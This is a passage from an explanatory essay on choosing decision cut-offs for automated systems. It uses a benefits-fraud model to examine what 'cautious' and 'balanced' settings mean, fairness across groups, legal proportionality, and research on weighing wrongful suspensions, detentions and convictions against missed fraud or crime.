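The settings described so far treat the probability of fraud as known, but the agency knows some probabilities much better than others. Suppose two claimants each have an estimated 15 per cent chance of fraud. One resembles 2,000 past claimants, of whom 300 committed fraud, so the true figure probably lies between 13 and 17 per cent. The other has an unusual work history and resembles only 20 past claimants, of whom three committed fraud. Her true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 36 per cent.

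With a cut-off of 9.1 per cent, the agency would suspend both. It could instead adopt a stricter rule:

suspend only if the lowest plausible probability is above the cut-off

It would then suspend the first claimant and pay the second. The agency can adjust the width of the range, and a wider range means it needs more evidence before it acts. It could also reverse the rule and suspend anyone whose highest plausible probability is above the cut-off, on the grounds that unfamiliar claims may hide new kinds of fraud. A claimant with an estimate of only 5 per cent, based on 20 past cases, could then lose her payment.

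Nagaraj and Lee handle this uncertainty by requiring the limits to hold under each of several assumptions about attackers, such as twice as many attacks or twice as many catastrophes. The setting is how far the list of assumptions extends. They leave out a coordinated attack because it would take an attacker too many resources, although it broke every limit in an earlier test with different safeguards.

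Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, applies the idea to investment. An organisation combines an AI system's recommendation with one from an established process that it has checked independently, and has to choose how much influence to give the AI. The proposed formula subtracts a penalty from the expected return:

penalty = λ × AI's share of the decision × Belief-at-Risk

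Belief-at-Risk is Dixon's measure of how dangerous it is to rely on current beliefs about the market. It multiplies three quantities: how uncertain the beliefs are, one plus the amount they have just changed, and the loss expected under them. If these are 0.5, 1.2 and 10, Belief-at-Risk is 6. The penalty for giving the AI full control is then 3 points when λ is 0.5 and 15 points when λ is 2.5. There is no penalty for giving it no control, however uncertain the market is.

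Dixon tested λ as a measure of appetite by replaying historical market data with stored AI outputs and varying only λ. The results include the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to its volatility.

| λ | AI's average share | AI recommendations rejected | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.746 | 2.0% | 0.625 |
| 1.0 | 0.675 | 3.0% | 0.498 |
| 1.5 | 0.620 | 4.2% | 0.441 |
| 2.5 | 0.539 | 6.2% | 0.393 |

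The control works as intended, since a higher λ gives the AI less influence. But each increase in λ also made the results worse, and following the AI alone would have given a ratio of about 1.56. In a separate test in which Dixon deliberately degraded the AI's outputs, the combination did better than the AI alone, at 0.99 against 0.83. In these tests, caution helped only when the AI was poor. The paper is a preprint, and a replay of one stretch of market history is weak evidence for any particular value of λ. The formula also relies on the established process being the safe choice, which may not be true in an organisation whose old methods are worse than the new ones.

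### When to hand a case to a person

A system can also decline to decide. If the agency counts harm in wrongful suspensions and has a ratio of ten, paying a claim with a fraud probability of p has an expected cost of 10p, and suspending it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Suppose an investigator always reaches the right answer but each review costs c in staff time and delay. The agency should ask for a review if

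the smaller of 10p and (1 − p) > c

If c is 0.3, the system pays claims scored below 3 per cent, suspends those above 70 per cent and refers the rest, about 1,250 of the 10,000 claims. If c is 0.6, it refers only claims scored between 6 and 40 per cent, about 630. An agency could therefore describe a wide referral range as cautious and a narrow one as bold, even if its view of how serious each error is had not changed.

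Investigators make mistakes, and they may make more with 1,250 files to read. If the agency stops payment until the investigator has finished, a wider band may also leave more honest claimants without rent money.

The same kind of control can apply to whole jobs. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from a research laboratory at the bank Santander, scores a job from 0 to 1 on four risks of automating it, including lost expertise and exposure to regulators. A score of 0.70 or more on any risk rules out full automation, as does a weighted average of 0.60 or more, so a job scoring 0.65 on all four still keeps a human supervisor. The researchers expect the weights to vary with an organisation's risk appetite. They tested the scheme on stylised job profiles, and it is not the bank's official policy. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026),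 a conceptual preprint without empirical results, also proposes referring decisions to people according to the risk and the sum involved, but leaves the thresholds to be set in later work "according to risk appetite".

### Why two "cautious" systems can behave in opposite ways

Suppose two benefits agencies use the same model on the same 10,000 claims, and both choose "cautious" from a menu. In the first agency's software, "cautious" means a limit of 200 wrongful suspensions. That agency catches 96 frauds and suspends about 300 people in all. In the second agency's software, it means missing no more than a fifth of all fraud. That agency catches 160 frauds but also suspends about 1,210 honest claimants. If both make their settings more cautious, the first will suspend fewer people and the second will suspend more.

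Two agencies that want to avoid the same harm can still get different results if their settings control different things. Suppose both want to avoid wrongful suspensions, but one uses a ratio of ten and the other a limit of 200 wrongful suspensions. If the number of frauds doubles to 400, suspicious claims are more likely to be fraudulent, so the agency with the ratio lowers its score cut-off. Its wrongful suspensions rise from 356 to about 720, while the other agency stays at 200 and misses much of the new fraud.

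The agencies could also disagree about the two ways of checking bank records. If the corrupted file turned up in one month in 200 instead of one in 100, the automatic check would average only five wrongful suspensions a month. An agency that is cautious about average harm would then switch to it, but one that is cautious about the worst 5 per cent of months would keep the manual check, because those months would still average 100 wrongful suspensions under the automatic one.

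When a system is in doubt, caution can also lead to opposite actions, depending on which one the designers regard as safe. In Dixon's system, greater caution means falling back on the established process. For the claimant with the unusual work history, it could mean that the agency pays her until it has better evidence, or stops her payments until she proves her case.

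## What can "balanced" mean?

A provider that sells the benefits agency a "balanced" setting could mean several things by the word. For the same model and 10,000 claims, three reasonable definitions lead the agency to suspend 16, 120 or 1,555 honest claimants. Other definitions concern menus, groups, legal rights or the process that the system replaced, and do not count errors this way.

### Three ways to balance two errors

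*Equal error rates* means that the agency wrongly suspends the same share of honest claimants as the share of frauds it misses:

honest claimants suspended / all honest claimants = frauds missed / all frauds

In the benefits case, this happens at a score of 1, halfway between the two groups' average scores, where both shares are about 16 per cent.

*Equal numbers* means that the agency makes as many errors of one kind as of the other:

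honest claimants suspended = frauds missed

The agency then suspends 200 people, exactly as many as there are frauds, but only 80 of them have committed one.

*Equal weight* means that the agency considers each wrongful suspension exactly as bad as each missed fraud. It therefore minimises the total number of errors:

honest claimants suspended + frauds missed

| Meaning of "balanced" | Cut-off as a probability | Honest claimants suspended | Frauds missed | Total errors | Implied trade-off ratio |
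|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 2.0% | 1,555 | 32 | 1,587 | 49 |
| Equal numbers | 19.9% | 120 | 120 | 240 | 4 |
| Equal weight | 50.0% | 16 | 166 | 182 | 1 |

None of these settings suits an official with a ratio of ten. The best setting for that official has a net benefit of about 80 frauds, compared with about 68 for equal numbers, about 33 for equal weight and 13 for equal error rates.

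The definitions give different cut-offs because fraud is rare. One per cent of honest claimants is 98 people, while one per cent of fraudulent claimants is two, so equal error rates produce 49 times as many wrongful suspensions as missed frauds. If half of all claims were fraudulent, all three definitions would give the same cut-off, with a ratio of one. If fraud fell to 1 per cent of claims, the cut-off for equal error rates would not change, but its implied ratio would rise to 99.

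Medical researchers have often missed this effect. Many choose the cut-off with the highest Youden's index, which adds the share of sick people whom a test detects to the share of healthy people whom it clears. In the benefits case, this cut-off also gives equal error rates, because the two groups' scores are equally spread out. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that the index gives the two errors equal weight only when half the population has the disease, although Youden wrote when he proposed it in 1950 that it treats them as equally undesirable. If a quarter has the disease, the index gives one missed case the same weight as three false alarms. If three-quarters have it, the weights are reversed. A cancer specialist who used the index would unintentionally weigh a missed lung cancer differently in men and women, because the disease is more common in men.

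Smits defends the index for some screening programmes, where a positive result means only a visit to a doctor. The same defence could apply to the agency if a flag led to a short phone call, but it is much weaker when the flag stops someone's rent money.

Scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, uses two of these definitions as defaults. Its guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, says that the library's models use a cut-off of 50 per cent. The library's tool for finding a better cut-off maximises "balanced accuracy", the average of the two shares in Youden's index. An agency would suspend 16 honest claimants if it relied on the first default and 1,555 if it relied on the second. The guide warns that a 50 per cent cut-off is unsuitable for most purposes and tells users to choose a measure that fits their case.

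Patient data show a similar divergence. Zerenner, Manohar and colleagues (2026), in *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, analysed a 30-point memory and thinking test taken by 1,094 people with Parkinson's disease. Patients who score at or below the cut-off count as impaired. Doctors had diagnosed some impairment at 22.2 per cent of visits, and for this outcome Youden's index gave a cut-off of 25 points and the equal-numbers rule gave 24. They had diagnosed dementia at only 2.3 per cent of visits, and for dementia the cut-offs were 23 and 17. The cut-off of 23 detected 78 per cent of dementia cases, but only 11 per cent of its positive results were correct. The cut-off of 17 detected 33 per cent, and 35 per cent of its positive results were correct. The base rate may not explain the whole gap, because dementia also affects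 scores differently from milder impairment. Zerenner and colleagues conclude that no single cut-off is best for every purpose. They also describe Youden's index as giving equal weight to both errors, the reading that Smits had corrected 16 years earlier.

Engineers who test fingerprint, face and iris recognition have long compared products by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where false matches and false rejections are equally common. NIST, the US standards agency, no longer recommends this measure in *IREX 10*, its evaluation of iris-recognition software, because that cut-off is usually far from those in real use. Elsewhere, NIST describes cut-offs that "balance" the two errors, and its example is a phone lock that lets a stranger in once in 10,000 attempts and shuts the owner out once in 100,000. Those rates differ by a factor of ten, so "balance" here means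 a sensible compromise, not equality.

Another common measure, F1, combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases that the system catches, and falls sharply if either is low. *Is 86% Recall Good Enough?*, an essay on an AI system that selects structures for inspection, recommends F1 to people who care about both errors roughly equally. But in the benefits case, the cut-off with the best F1 is almost the same as the cut-off for equal numbers, so choosing it means treating a missed fraud as about four times as bad as a wrongful suspension.

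Even officials who agree on a ratio could disagree about balance. Suppose they settle on a ratio of ten, so that one missed fraud counts as much as ten wrongful suspensions, and one of them thinks a balanced setting should cause equal total harm from each kind of error. The agency would then suspend about 630 honest claimants and miss 63 frauds, for a total harm equivalent to about 1,260 wrongful suspensions. The setting that minimises total harm suspends 356 honest claimants and misses 84 frauds, for a total of about 1,200. Splitting the harm evenly therefore makes the total slightly larger and nearly doubles the number of honest people who lose their payments.

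### The middle of a menu

On a menu of "cautious", "balanced" and "bold", "balanced" may mean only that the option lies between the other two. Its effect then depends on what else the provider offers. If the ratios on offer were 5, 10 and 20, the agency would suspend 356 honest claimants by choosing the middle one. If the provider replaced the 5 with a 40, the middle ratio would be 20, and the agency would suspend 723 by choosing it.

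Investment funds have used such labels for decades, and funds with the same label can hold very different mixes of assets. SuperGuide (2026), an Australian guide to retirement saving, reports on 22 pension options labelled "Balanced", which hold between 50 and 75.5 per cent of savers' money in growth assets, mainly shares. If growth assets fell by 40 per cent and everything else held its value, savers in the lowest option would lose 20 per cent of their money and those in the highest about 30 per cent. The labels also overlap. "Conservative" options hold up to 56.2 per cent in growth assets, more than the lowest "Balanced" option, and some "Growth" options hold only 70 per cent, less than the highest "Balanced" one.

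An official definition has not made the label "balanced" consistent in Australia. Money Management, an Australian trade magazine, quotes regulations that describe a "balanced investment option" as one with as close as practicable to 70 per cent in growth assets. The research firm Chant West uses "Balanced" only for options with 41 to 60 per cent, so it would class the regulations' balanced option as "Growth". Chant West's general manager told SuperGuide that "the labels mean nothing", though the article accepts that they may help savers compare options within one fund.

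Automated investment advisers have the same problem. Amy Arnott of the research firm Morningstar compared the portfolios that various services would recommend to two hypothetical investors (reported in ThinkAdvisor, *Robo Portfolios Vary Widely for Same Client Profile*, 2023). The portfolios for the same investor could differ significantly.

In April 2011 the Association of British Insurers renamed its "balanced" fund category "mixed investment 40% to 85% shares", according to MoneySavingExpert (2011). The association had found that about 80 per cent of people thought a "cautious managed" fund was a low-risk investment, Investment Week reports, although such a fund could hold up to 60 per cent of its money in shares. The investment managers' trade body adopted the same ranges in 2012, according to Portfolio Adviser's *ima confirms replacements for managed sector names*. The new name is clumsy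 and its range is still wide, but savers can see what they are buying. A fraud-detection provider could similarly replace "balanced" with "suspends about three honest claimants for every fraud caught", as long as it updated the figure when the base rate changed.

### Equal burdens on different groups

"Balanced" can also mean that errors fall equally on different groups of people. Police forces have made such claims about face recognition. For the agency, it would most obviously mean that honest claimants in every group face the same chance of a wrongful suspension. This can conflict with applying the same cut-off to everyone.

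Suppose the 10,000 claims come equally from two regions, and 3 per cent of claims are fraudulent in the north and 1 per cent in the south. The model takes this difference into account and is calibrated in both regions. At a ratio of ten, the agency suspends any claim with a probability of fraud above 9.1 per cent, wherever it comes from. It suspends 5.6 per cent of honest northern claims but only 1.6 per cent of honest southern ones, because more northern claims, both honest and fraudulent, are above the cut-off.

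The agency could make both rates 3.6 per cent without changing the total number of people it wrongly suspends. To do so, it would have to suspend southerners whose probability of fraud was above 4.8 per cent, but northerners only if theirs was above 13.3 per cent. A southerner with a 10 per cent probability of fraud would lose her payment, while a northerner with the same probability would keep his. The agency would also catch 116 frauds instead of 121.

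| | One cut-off for all | Equal rates of wrongful suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off in the north | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| Cut-off in the south | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| Honest northerners suspended | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Honest southerners suspended | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Frauds caught | 121 | 116 |

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. The best rule for getting the greatest benefit from a given cost of detention uses a single cut-off for everyone, but the best rule that also equalizes rates of wrongful detention almost always uses a different cut-off for each group. Two groups with the same base rate can still have unequal error rates, because one may contain more people with very high and very low scores.

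A study measured the conflict using records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. A single cut-off that detained 30 per cent of all defendants would have detained 32 per cent of the black defendants who were not arrested for a violent crime in the following two years, compared with 14 per cent of the white defendants who were not. Making these rates equal while detaining the same number of people would have increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7 per cent, and about 14 per cent of those detained would have been people whom the single cut-off would have released. Detaining equal shares of black and white defendants would have increased violent crime by an estimated 9 per cent.

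Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal rates of wrongful flags are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher who marks two classes equally well, with 80 per cent of the B grades correct in each. The second class has more students who deserve a B. As a result, 40 per cent of its A-standard students wrongly get a B, compared with 10 per cent in the first class. One of these students complains that being in the second class made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that the teacher applied the same standard to everyone, so the student can complain about his own grade but not about unfairness to his class.

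Long argues that a cut-off is fair if it gives proper weight to what each error does to the people concerned. If pretrial detention does more damage to black defendants and their communities, a higher cut-off for them could be fair because of that extra damage, not because of the unequal error rates. By this reasoning, the agency should ask whether a missed payment does more harm in the north, where people may have fewer savings, before adjusting for error rates.

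Long's argument is persuasive where the probabilities are sound, but it is hard to show that they are. Long himself notes that arrest records can be deeply biased. If investigators have always examined northern claims more closely, they will have found more northern fraud, and the 3 per cent figure may partly reflect their own past choices. An honest northerner also bears a heavier burden because of other people's fraud, and may reasonably want compensation or a faster review even if she accepts the cut-off.

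A single cut-off does not guarantee equal treatment either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a decision-maker who wants to release every white defendant and detains anyone with a risk above 30 per cent. He sorts black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores individual information about white defendants and gives each of them their average risk of 20 per cent. His scores are calibrated and his cut-off is the same for everyone, but he detains only black defendants.

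### Proportionality in law

Courts in Europe and elsewhere use "balance" in another sense when a public body interferes with someone's rights. The test of *proportionality* first requires a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud, and then has three parts. The measure must be capable of advancing the aim (*suitability*). The public body must not have a less harmful way to achieve the aim equally well (*necessity*). The harm to the person's rights must not be excessive relative to the aim's importance (*fair balance*). The UK Supreme Court set out a version of this test in the 2013 case Bank Mellat v HM Treasury.

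The agency's system would probably pass the suitability test, because suspending high-scoring claims does stop some fraud. The necessity test is harder to pass. If the agency could obtain the better model described earlier at a reasonable cost, it would struggle to justify the old one, which wrongly suspends more than three times as many people to stop the same number of frauds. A court might also ask why the agency stops payments before an investigator has looked at the claim, when it could often keep paying the claimant during the review.

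Fair balance, like the trade-off ratio, involves a judgement about weight, but a court does not simply add up errors. It may give great weight to one family losing its home, even if the total savings are large. It could also find that the aim does not justify suspension without a hearing, whatever the cut-off. In other cases, several cut-offs could be lawful, because proportionality limits what an agency may do but does not usually identify one best setting.

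The District Court of The Hague applied this kind of reasoning in 2020 to SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to identify people at higher risk of committing benefit or tax fraud. The court accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in fighting fraud, but held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that interest and the right to private life, mainly because the system was not transparent enough for anyone to check. The judgment concerned the legislation as a whole, so a different cut-off would not have made it lawful.

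### No more harm than before

An agency might call a setting balanced if it does no more harm than the process it replaces. *Is 86% Recall Good Enough?* suggests this kind of comparison for structural inspection, where the useful question is how many defects human inspectors miss now.

Suppose the agency's caseworkers used to check claims by hand, wrongly suspending 300 honest claimants and catching 60 frauds. With the original model, the agency could catch 110 frauds while still suspending 300 honest claimants, or suspend only 57 honest claimants while still catching 60 frauds. Every setting between these two would reduce at least one kind of error without increasing the other. The comparison rules out a setting that suspends 723 people, but it does not determine how the agency should divide the improvement between taxpayers and honest claimants.

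The old process may also be a low standard, because the caseworkers may have been careless or prejudiced. The 300 people whom the system wrongly suspends may be different from those the caseworkers wrongly suspended, and perhaps concentrated in one region. They may also find it harder to get a mistake corrected than people who could speak to the caseworker who made it.

Some analysts instead compare a model with chance, but accuracy is a poor guide here too. Suspending 2 per cent of claims at random would catch only about four frauds, yet it would produce fewer errors (392) than the model does at a ratio of ten (440).

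### Is any setting neutral?

Officials may prefer a setting that doesn't require them to judge which type of error is worse. Equal weight looks like the best candidate because it counts every error once. If the agency has no idea which type is worse, it could argue that treating them alike is the only impartial choice.

This argument depends on what the agency counts. Giving each error equal weight produces a ratio of one, and giving each group's error rate equal weight produces a ratio of 49. If the agency counted days without income or pounds lost, it would get other ratios. Each method gives equal weight to something, and impartiality alone does not determine what that should be. The agency is also less ignorant than the argument assumes, since it can find out what happens to people who miss a payment and how much a typical fraud costs.

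Smits also notes that every cut-off implies some ratio, so the agency cannot avoid choosing one. This holds as long as a higher score always means a higher probability of fraud. Switching the system off also implies a ratio, because an agency that suspends nobody is treating missed fraud as almost harmless compared with wrongful suspension. Smits does not ask for a precise ratio, since even a rough view of which error matters more is a better basis for a cut-off than a formula that conceals the choice.

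### The case for a labelled middle option

A labelled middle option still has some merit. Most people who set up a system cannot judge whether 9.1 or 4.8 per cent is the right cut-off, and they need a reasonable starting point. The ends of a scale are often mistakes, since an agency would suspend everybody at the lowest possible cut-off and nobody at the highest. A provider that has seen hundreds of similar agencies may also know more about sensible settings than a new customer.

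Research on retirement savings gives this view some support. In *How Much Is Investor Autonomy Worth?* (2002), Benartzi and Thaler showed employees the range of retirement incomes they could expect from the portfolio they had chosen and from the median portfolio of their colleagues. Most found the median portfolio at least as attractive as their own.

Benartzi and Thaler also found that participants were more likely to prefer a given portfolio when it was in the middle of the menu than when it was at the end. Simonson and Tversky had found the same tendency with cameras in *Choice in Context* (1992). People split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one, but when the researchers added a much more expensive model, 57 per cent chose the mid-priced one. A provider can therefore influence which setting customers choose by deciding what to put on either side of it.

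Defaults have a similar effect. Johnson and Goldstein, in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42 per cent agreed to become donors, while 82 per cent remained donors when the default was to donate. In a third group, which had no default and had to choose, 79 per cent agreed.

In these experiments, individuals made choices, often hypothetical, about their own money, purchases or bodies. An agency with analysts and a legal duty to give reasons might resist such effects better, or it might leave the default alone because nobody gets blamed for choosing "balanced". Either way, wide use of a middle setting is poor evidence that its users agree with the ratio it implies, particularly if they have never seen that ratio. The provider could keep a convenient middle option and print its expected errors next to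 the label. It could also follow the third group's example and require each agency to choose between described outcomes before the system will run.

### What a claim of balance must specify

For anyone to check a claim that a setting is balanced, the claim has to identify the harms and benefits being weighed and the people who bear or receive them. It also needs a measure of balance and an alternative for comparison. The agency could make such a claim for the setting that matches its old caseworkers:

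*Among this year's 10,000 claims, we expect to suspend 300 honest claimants, the same number as under hand checks, and to stop 110 frauds instead of 60. At this cut-off, we treat one missed fraud as being as bad as between eight and nine wrongful suspensions. We apply the same cut-off in both regions, so honest claimants in the north are more likely to be suspended than those in the south.*

A claimants' group could dispute almost every part of this statement. It could argue that stopping one fraud is not worth eight wrongful suspensions, that the agency should pay people during a review, or that the north has already suffered from years of closer investigation. If the agency had only called its setting "balanced", the group would not have known what to dispute.

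## How can harm be weighed against benefit?

The agency arrived at its claim that one missed fraud is as bad as eight or nine wrongful suspensions by matching the number of people its old caseworkers had wrongly suspended. Matching the caseworkers' record does not show that the ratio is right. To defend a ratio, the agency needs evidence of how bad each outcome is. It could ask people to compare the harms, ask which error they think is worse, have its managers name a ratio, or work backwards from past decisions. Most of the research comes from criminal justice, where the stakes are higher but the problem is the same.

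### Comparing jail with crime

Economists often compare different kinds of harm by pricing them in money. Many of the prices come from surveys of, for example, how much people would pay to cut local crime by 10 per cent. The answers depend partly on how rich the respondents are. Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, instead asked people to compare time in jail directly with being the victim of a crime.

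Respondents first listed what would be hard about each experience. They then chose between, say, spending a month in jail and suffering a burglary. Anyone who chose jail was then offered a longer term, such as a year, against the same crime. After a few rounds, each respondent said how much time in jail would be as bad as the crime. The survey covered burglary, robbery and serious assault. In UVA Law's podcast *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, Stevenson explains that she asked respondents about themselves because they would have assumed that a stranger in jail had done something bad and discounted his suffering.

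The median respondent considered a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as a serious assault. According to the researchers' summary in The Appeal, *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, nearly a third of the sample said they or a loved one had been in jail, and their median answers were almost the same as everyone else's.

On these figures, detaining someone for a month does more good than harm only if it prevents, on average, more than one serious assault, ten robberies or 30 burglaries. Courts cannot predict crime nearly that well. In a study of one widely used risk tool, defendants in the highest-risk group had a 2.5 per cent chance of being arrested for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to detain 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that detention to prevent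 crime almost never passes the cost-benefit test that they find in American law, although nearly 500,000 people are in jail awaiting trial on any day. Their conclusion does not cover defendants whom courts hold because they might flee.

The median hides enormous disagreement. Carter (2021), in *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention*, reproduces the spread of answers for assault. Dividing a month by each answer gives the chance of an assault at which that respondent should be indifferent about a month's detention:

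| Position among respondents | Time in jail as bad as a serious assault | Cut-off for a month's detention |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 day | No probability is high enough |
| 25th percentile | 5 days | No probability is high enough |
| Median | 1 month | 100% |
| 75th percentile | 6 months | 17% |
| 90th percentile | 3.5 years | 2.4% |

If every violent offence were as bad as a serious assault, the respondent at the 90th percentile could only just support detaining everyone in the highest-risk group. The study is therefore strong evidence that most people dread jail, but weaker evidence for any particular cut-off.

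The calculation also assumes that every day in jail is equally bad. But a detainee may find the first night the worst, or may lose her job only in the second week. In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, Stevenson, Mayson, Bambauer and Roth admit that people may be poor at imagining either jail or being a victim of crime, and that the method leaves out harm to families and neighbourhoods. Bambauer and Roth (2021) had independently used the same method to judge whether prison sentences are out of proportion to the harm of the crime. They found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference by gender.

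The benefits agency could ask people how many weeks without income would be as bad as some other misfortune, but it would struggle to describe fraud as a misfortune they might suffer. Respondents can imagine being burgled, but a fraud of £10,000 costs each of 30 million taxpayers about a thirtieth of a penny. The agency would probably have to go back to comparing the harms in money.

### Why correct decisions count

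Jail harms people who would have committed a crime as well as people who would not. Wheeler makes this point about pretrial detention, arguing that deserving the harm "does not make it go away". Counting the harm to both groups has a large effect on the cut-off for detention.

Suppose a month in jail and a serious assault are equally bad, as the median respondent thought. A court that counts only the harm from errors will give equal weight to a needless month of detention and a missed assault. Its trade-off ratio is one, so it detains anyone with more than a 50 per cent chance of committing an assault. But correctly detaining a future attacker also imposes a month in jail, which is as bad as the assault it prevents. Even a correct detention therefore has no net benefit, so the cut-off should be 100 per cent.

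Cullerne Bown notes that legal scholars since Kaplan have repeatedly reduced the four possible outcomes of a trial to the two errors, convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. Kaplan himself treated this as a convenience. Leaving out the correct decisions changes the ratio unless they have no value, or each is exactly as good as the opposite decision in the same case would have been bad.

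An official at the benefits agency might score a missed fraud at −10, a wrongful suspension at −1, and both correct decisions at zero, which gives a ratio of ten. If she then scores paying an honest claimant at +1, because the agency exists to help people with their rent, the difference between paying and suspending that claimant becomes 2. The ratio falls to five and the agency wrongly suspends 158 people instead of 356, even though her view of the two errors has not changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking how much worse it is to suspend an honest claimant than to pay one, because the answer takes the value of the correct decision into account.

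### Asking which error is worse

The most famous view on which error is worse is Blackstone's, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as a trade-off ratio, this makes a false acquittal a tenth as bad as a false conviction. Lawyers have long assumed that the public broadly agrees. Since 1985 the General Social Survey, an American poll, has periodically asked which is worse, "to convict an innocent person, or to let a guilty person go free". Across its surveys, 74 per cent of respondents chose convicting the innocent person.

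Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, began to doubt this result by accident. In an earlier study of fingerprint evidence, they had asked 689 people to rate the seriousness of each error from one to six. False convictions averaged 5.78 and false acquittals 5.10, but nearly half the sample rated both errors equally, an answer the General Social Survey had not offered.

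Garrett and Mitchell then asked more than 12,000 people, across seven studies, which error at trial "causes more harm to society", and let them answer that the two were equally bad. Sixty-one per cent said the errors were equally bad, 25 per cent said false convictions were worse and 14 per cent said false acquittals were. In a version with more options, only 13 per cent considered convicting an innocent person "much more harmful", although Blackstone's ratio would seem to require at least that judgement.

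Support for Blackstone's side thus falls from 74 to 25 per cent. The extra option probably explains most of the fall, although the new wording adds a reference to harm to society. Among people who picked one error in the new surveys, about 64 per cent picked false convictions. Respondents did not give a numerical ratio under either wording. Taken literally, a ratio of one would let a jury convict anyone who was more likely guilty than not, and perhaps few of the 61 per cent meant that.

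Garrett and Mitchell describe a case that shows how hard such answers are to interpret. A lawyer in Texas asked 61 prospective jurors whether they agreed with Blackstone's ratio, and 49 said they did not. The appeal court pointed out that some might have thought ten was too high or too low, while others might have rejected the idea that any error was acceptable.

People's answers nevertheless predict what they do. In one mock trial, 58 per cent of those most concerned about false acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25 per cent of those most concerned about false convictions, although everybody saw the same evidence. The attitudes also seem hard to change. In newer research described in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, a defence lawyer's appeal to Blackstone did not make conviction-prone mock jurors more reluctant to convict. The same project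 found that attitudes to error affected whether people would identify a suspect but had little effect on whether they would call the police. A benefits agency should therefore be wary of borrowing a ratio from a survey about trials.

Even a perfectly worded question about one case would leave out some consequences. Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, argues that the usual defence of Blackstone counts only the harm from errors in individual cases and leaves out how the whole system responds. He suggests that a strong preference for acquittal could leave innocent defendants worse off. Similarly, a lenient benefits agency might attract more fraud and lose public support for the benefit, while a harsh one might frighten honest people out of applying. A respondent thinking about one claimant's rent is unlikely to consider either effect.

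### Asking the officials in charge

From about 2009, Philadelphia's probation department used a model to forecast which people under its supervision would commit serious crimes. The criminologist Richard Berk, who had helped develop the model, asked managers to state how many people they would wrongly treat as dangerous to avoid missing one who was dangerous. His team used this ratio to train the model, so changing the ratio means training the model again.

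Durham Constabulary, a police force in northern England, did something similar in the late 2010s with its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). HART forecast whether people in custody would reoffend, to help officers decide who could join a rehabilitation programme as an alternative to prosecution. Its designers deliberately treated underestimating someone's risk as worse than overestimating it. Philadelphia has since replaced its first model with revised versions, and Durham had stopped using HART by 2021.

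A stated ratio is valuable because outsiders can challenge it. But the ratio also determines how much work staff must handle. Suppose the benefits agency has enough investigators to review 250 suspensions. A ratio of five produces 247 suspensions, a ratio of ten 472 and a ratio of twenty 865. A director who sees these totals before choosing will be strongly tempted to pick five because it fits her staffing, then present it as her judgment of how harm compares with benefit. If she got more investigators the next year and raised the ratio to ten, that would show that her staff budget had determined the original ratio.

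The agency could guard against this by asking for the ratio before anyone calculates the workload, then asking again with a different staffing assumption. If capacity determines the cut-off, calling it a capacity limit would be more honest, because claimants could then ask for more investigators instead of debating a value judgement that nobody made.

The information officials have also affects how they weigh harms. Aharoni (2021) surveyed 178 American prosecutors and found that those who had not seen the cost of imprisonment recommended sentences nearly a third longer than those who had. The agency's managers might likewise choose a lower ratio after reading about what happened to people whose payments stopped. Most officials know far more about the cost of fraud than about the harm to these people.

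### Working backwards from past decisions

If nobody can state a convincing ratio, the agency can look for the one it already uses. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook approached this problem in systems that remove bullying and harassment. According to the paper, many systems acquired their settings through rules of thumb, inertia or mistakes. The method is to find p, the share of cases right at the cut-off that warranted action, and then run the cut-off formula in reverse to get the implied ratio, (1 − p)/p.

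In an invented example, doctors give chemotherapy to women whose chance of cancer is at least 25 per cent, so they are treating a missed cancer as three times as bad as needless treatment. They give it to men whose chance is at least about 16 per cent, so for men they are treating a missed cancer as about five times as bad. The doctors may have a good reason for the difference, or they may have overestimated the men's risk without noticing, which comparing the two ratios would reveal.

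Few cases fall exactly on the cut-off, so the team fits a line through the results for cases on both sides of it. A simple average would underestimate p because low-scoring posts are much more common than high-scoring ones. The paper demonstrates the method with hypothetical ratios and reports none from Facebook's own systems, so it doesn't show how the company weighed the two errors.

Human reviewers do not record a score, but Bakalar and colleagues show how to estimate their cut-off from their error rates. The method assumes that a reviewer's impressions of good and bad cases follow two overlapping bell curves, as the agency's scores do. If t is the reviewer's cut-off and d is the distance between the averages of the curves, then

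r = (honest claims / fraudulent claims) × e^(−td + d²/2)

The agency's old caseworkers wrongly suspended 300 of 9,800 honest claimants and caught 60 of 200 frauds. That gives a t of about 1.87 and a d of about 1.35, compared with a d of 2 for the program. The implied ratio is just under ten, which means the caseworkers acted as if one missed fraud were as bad as nearly ten wrongful suspensions, though they never discussed how to weigh the two.

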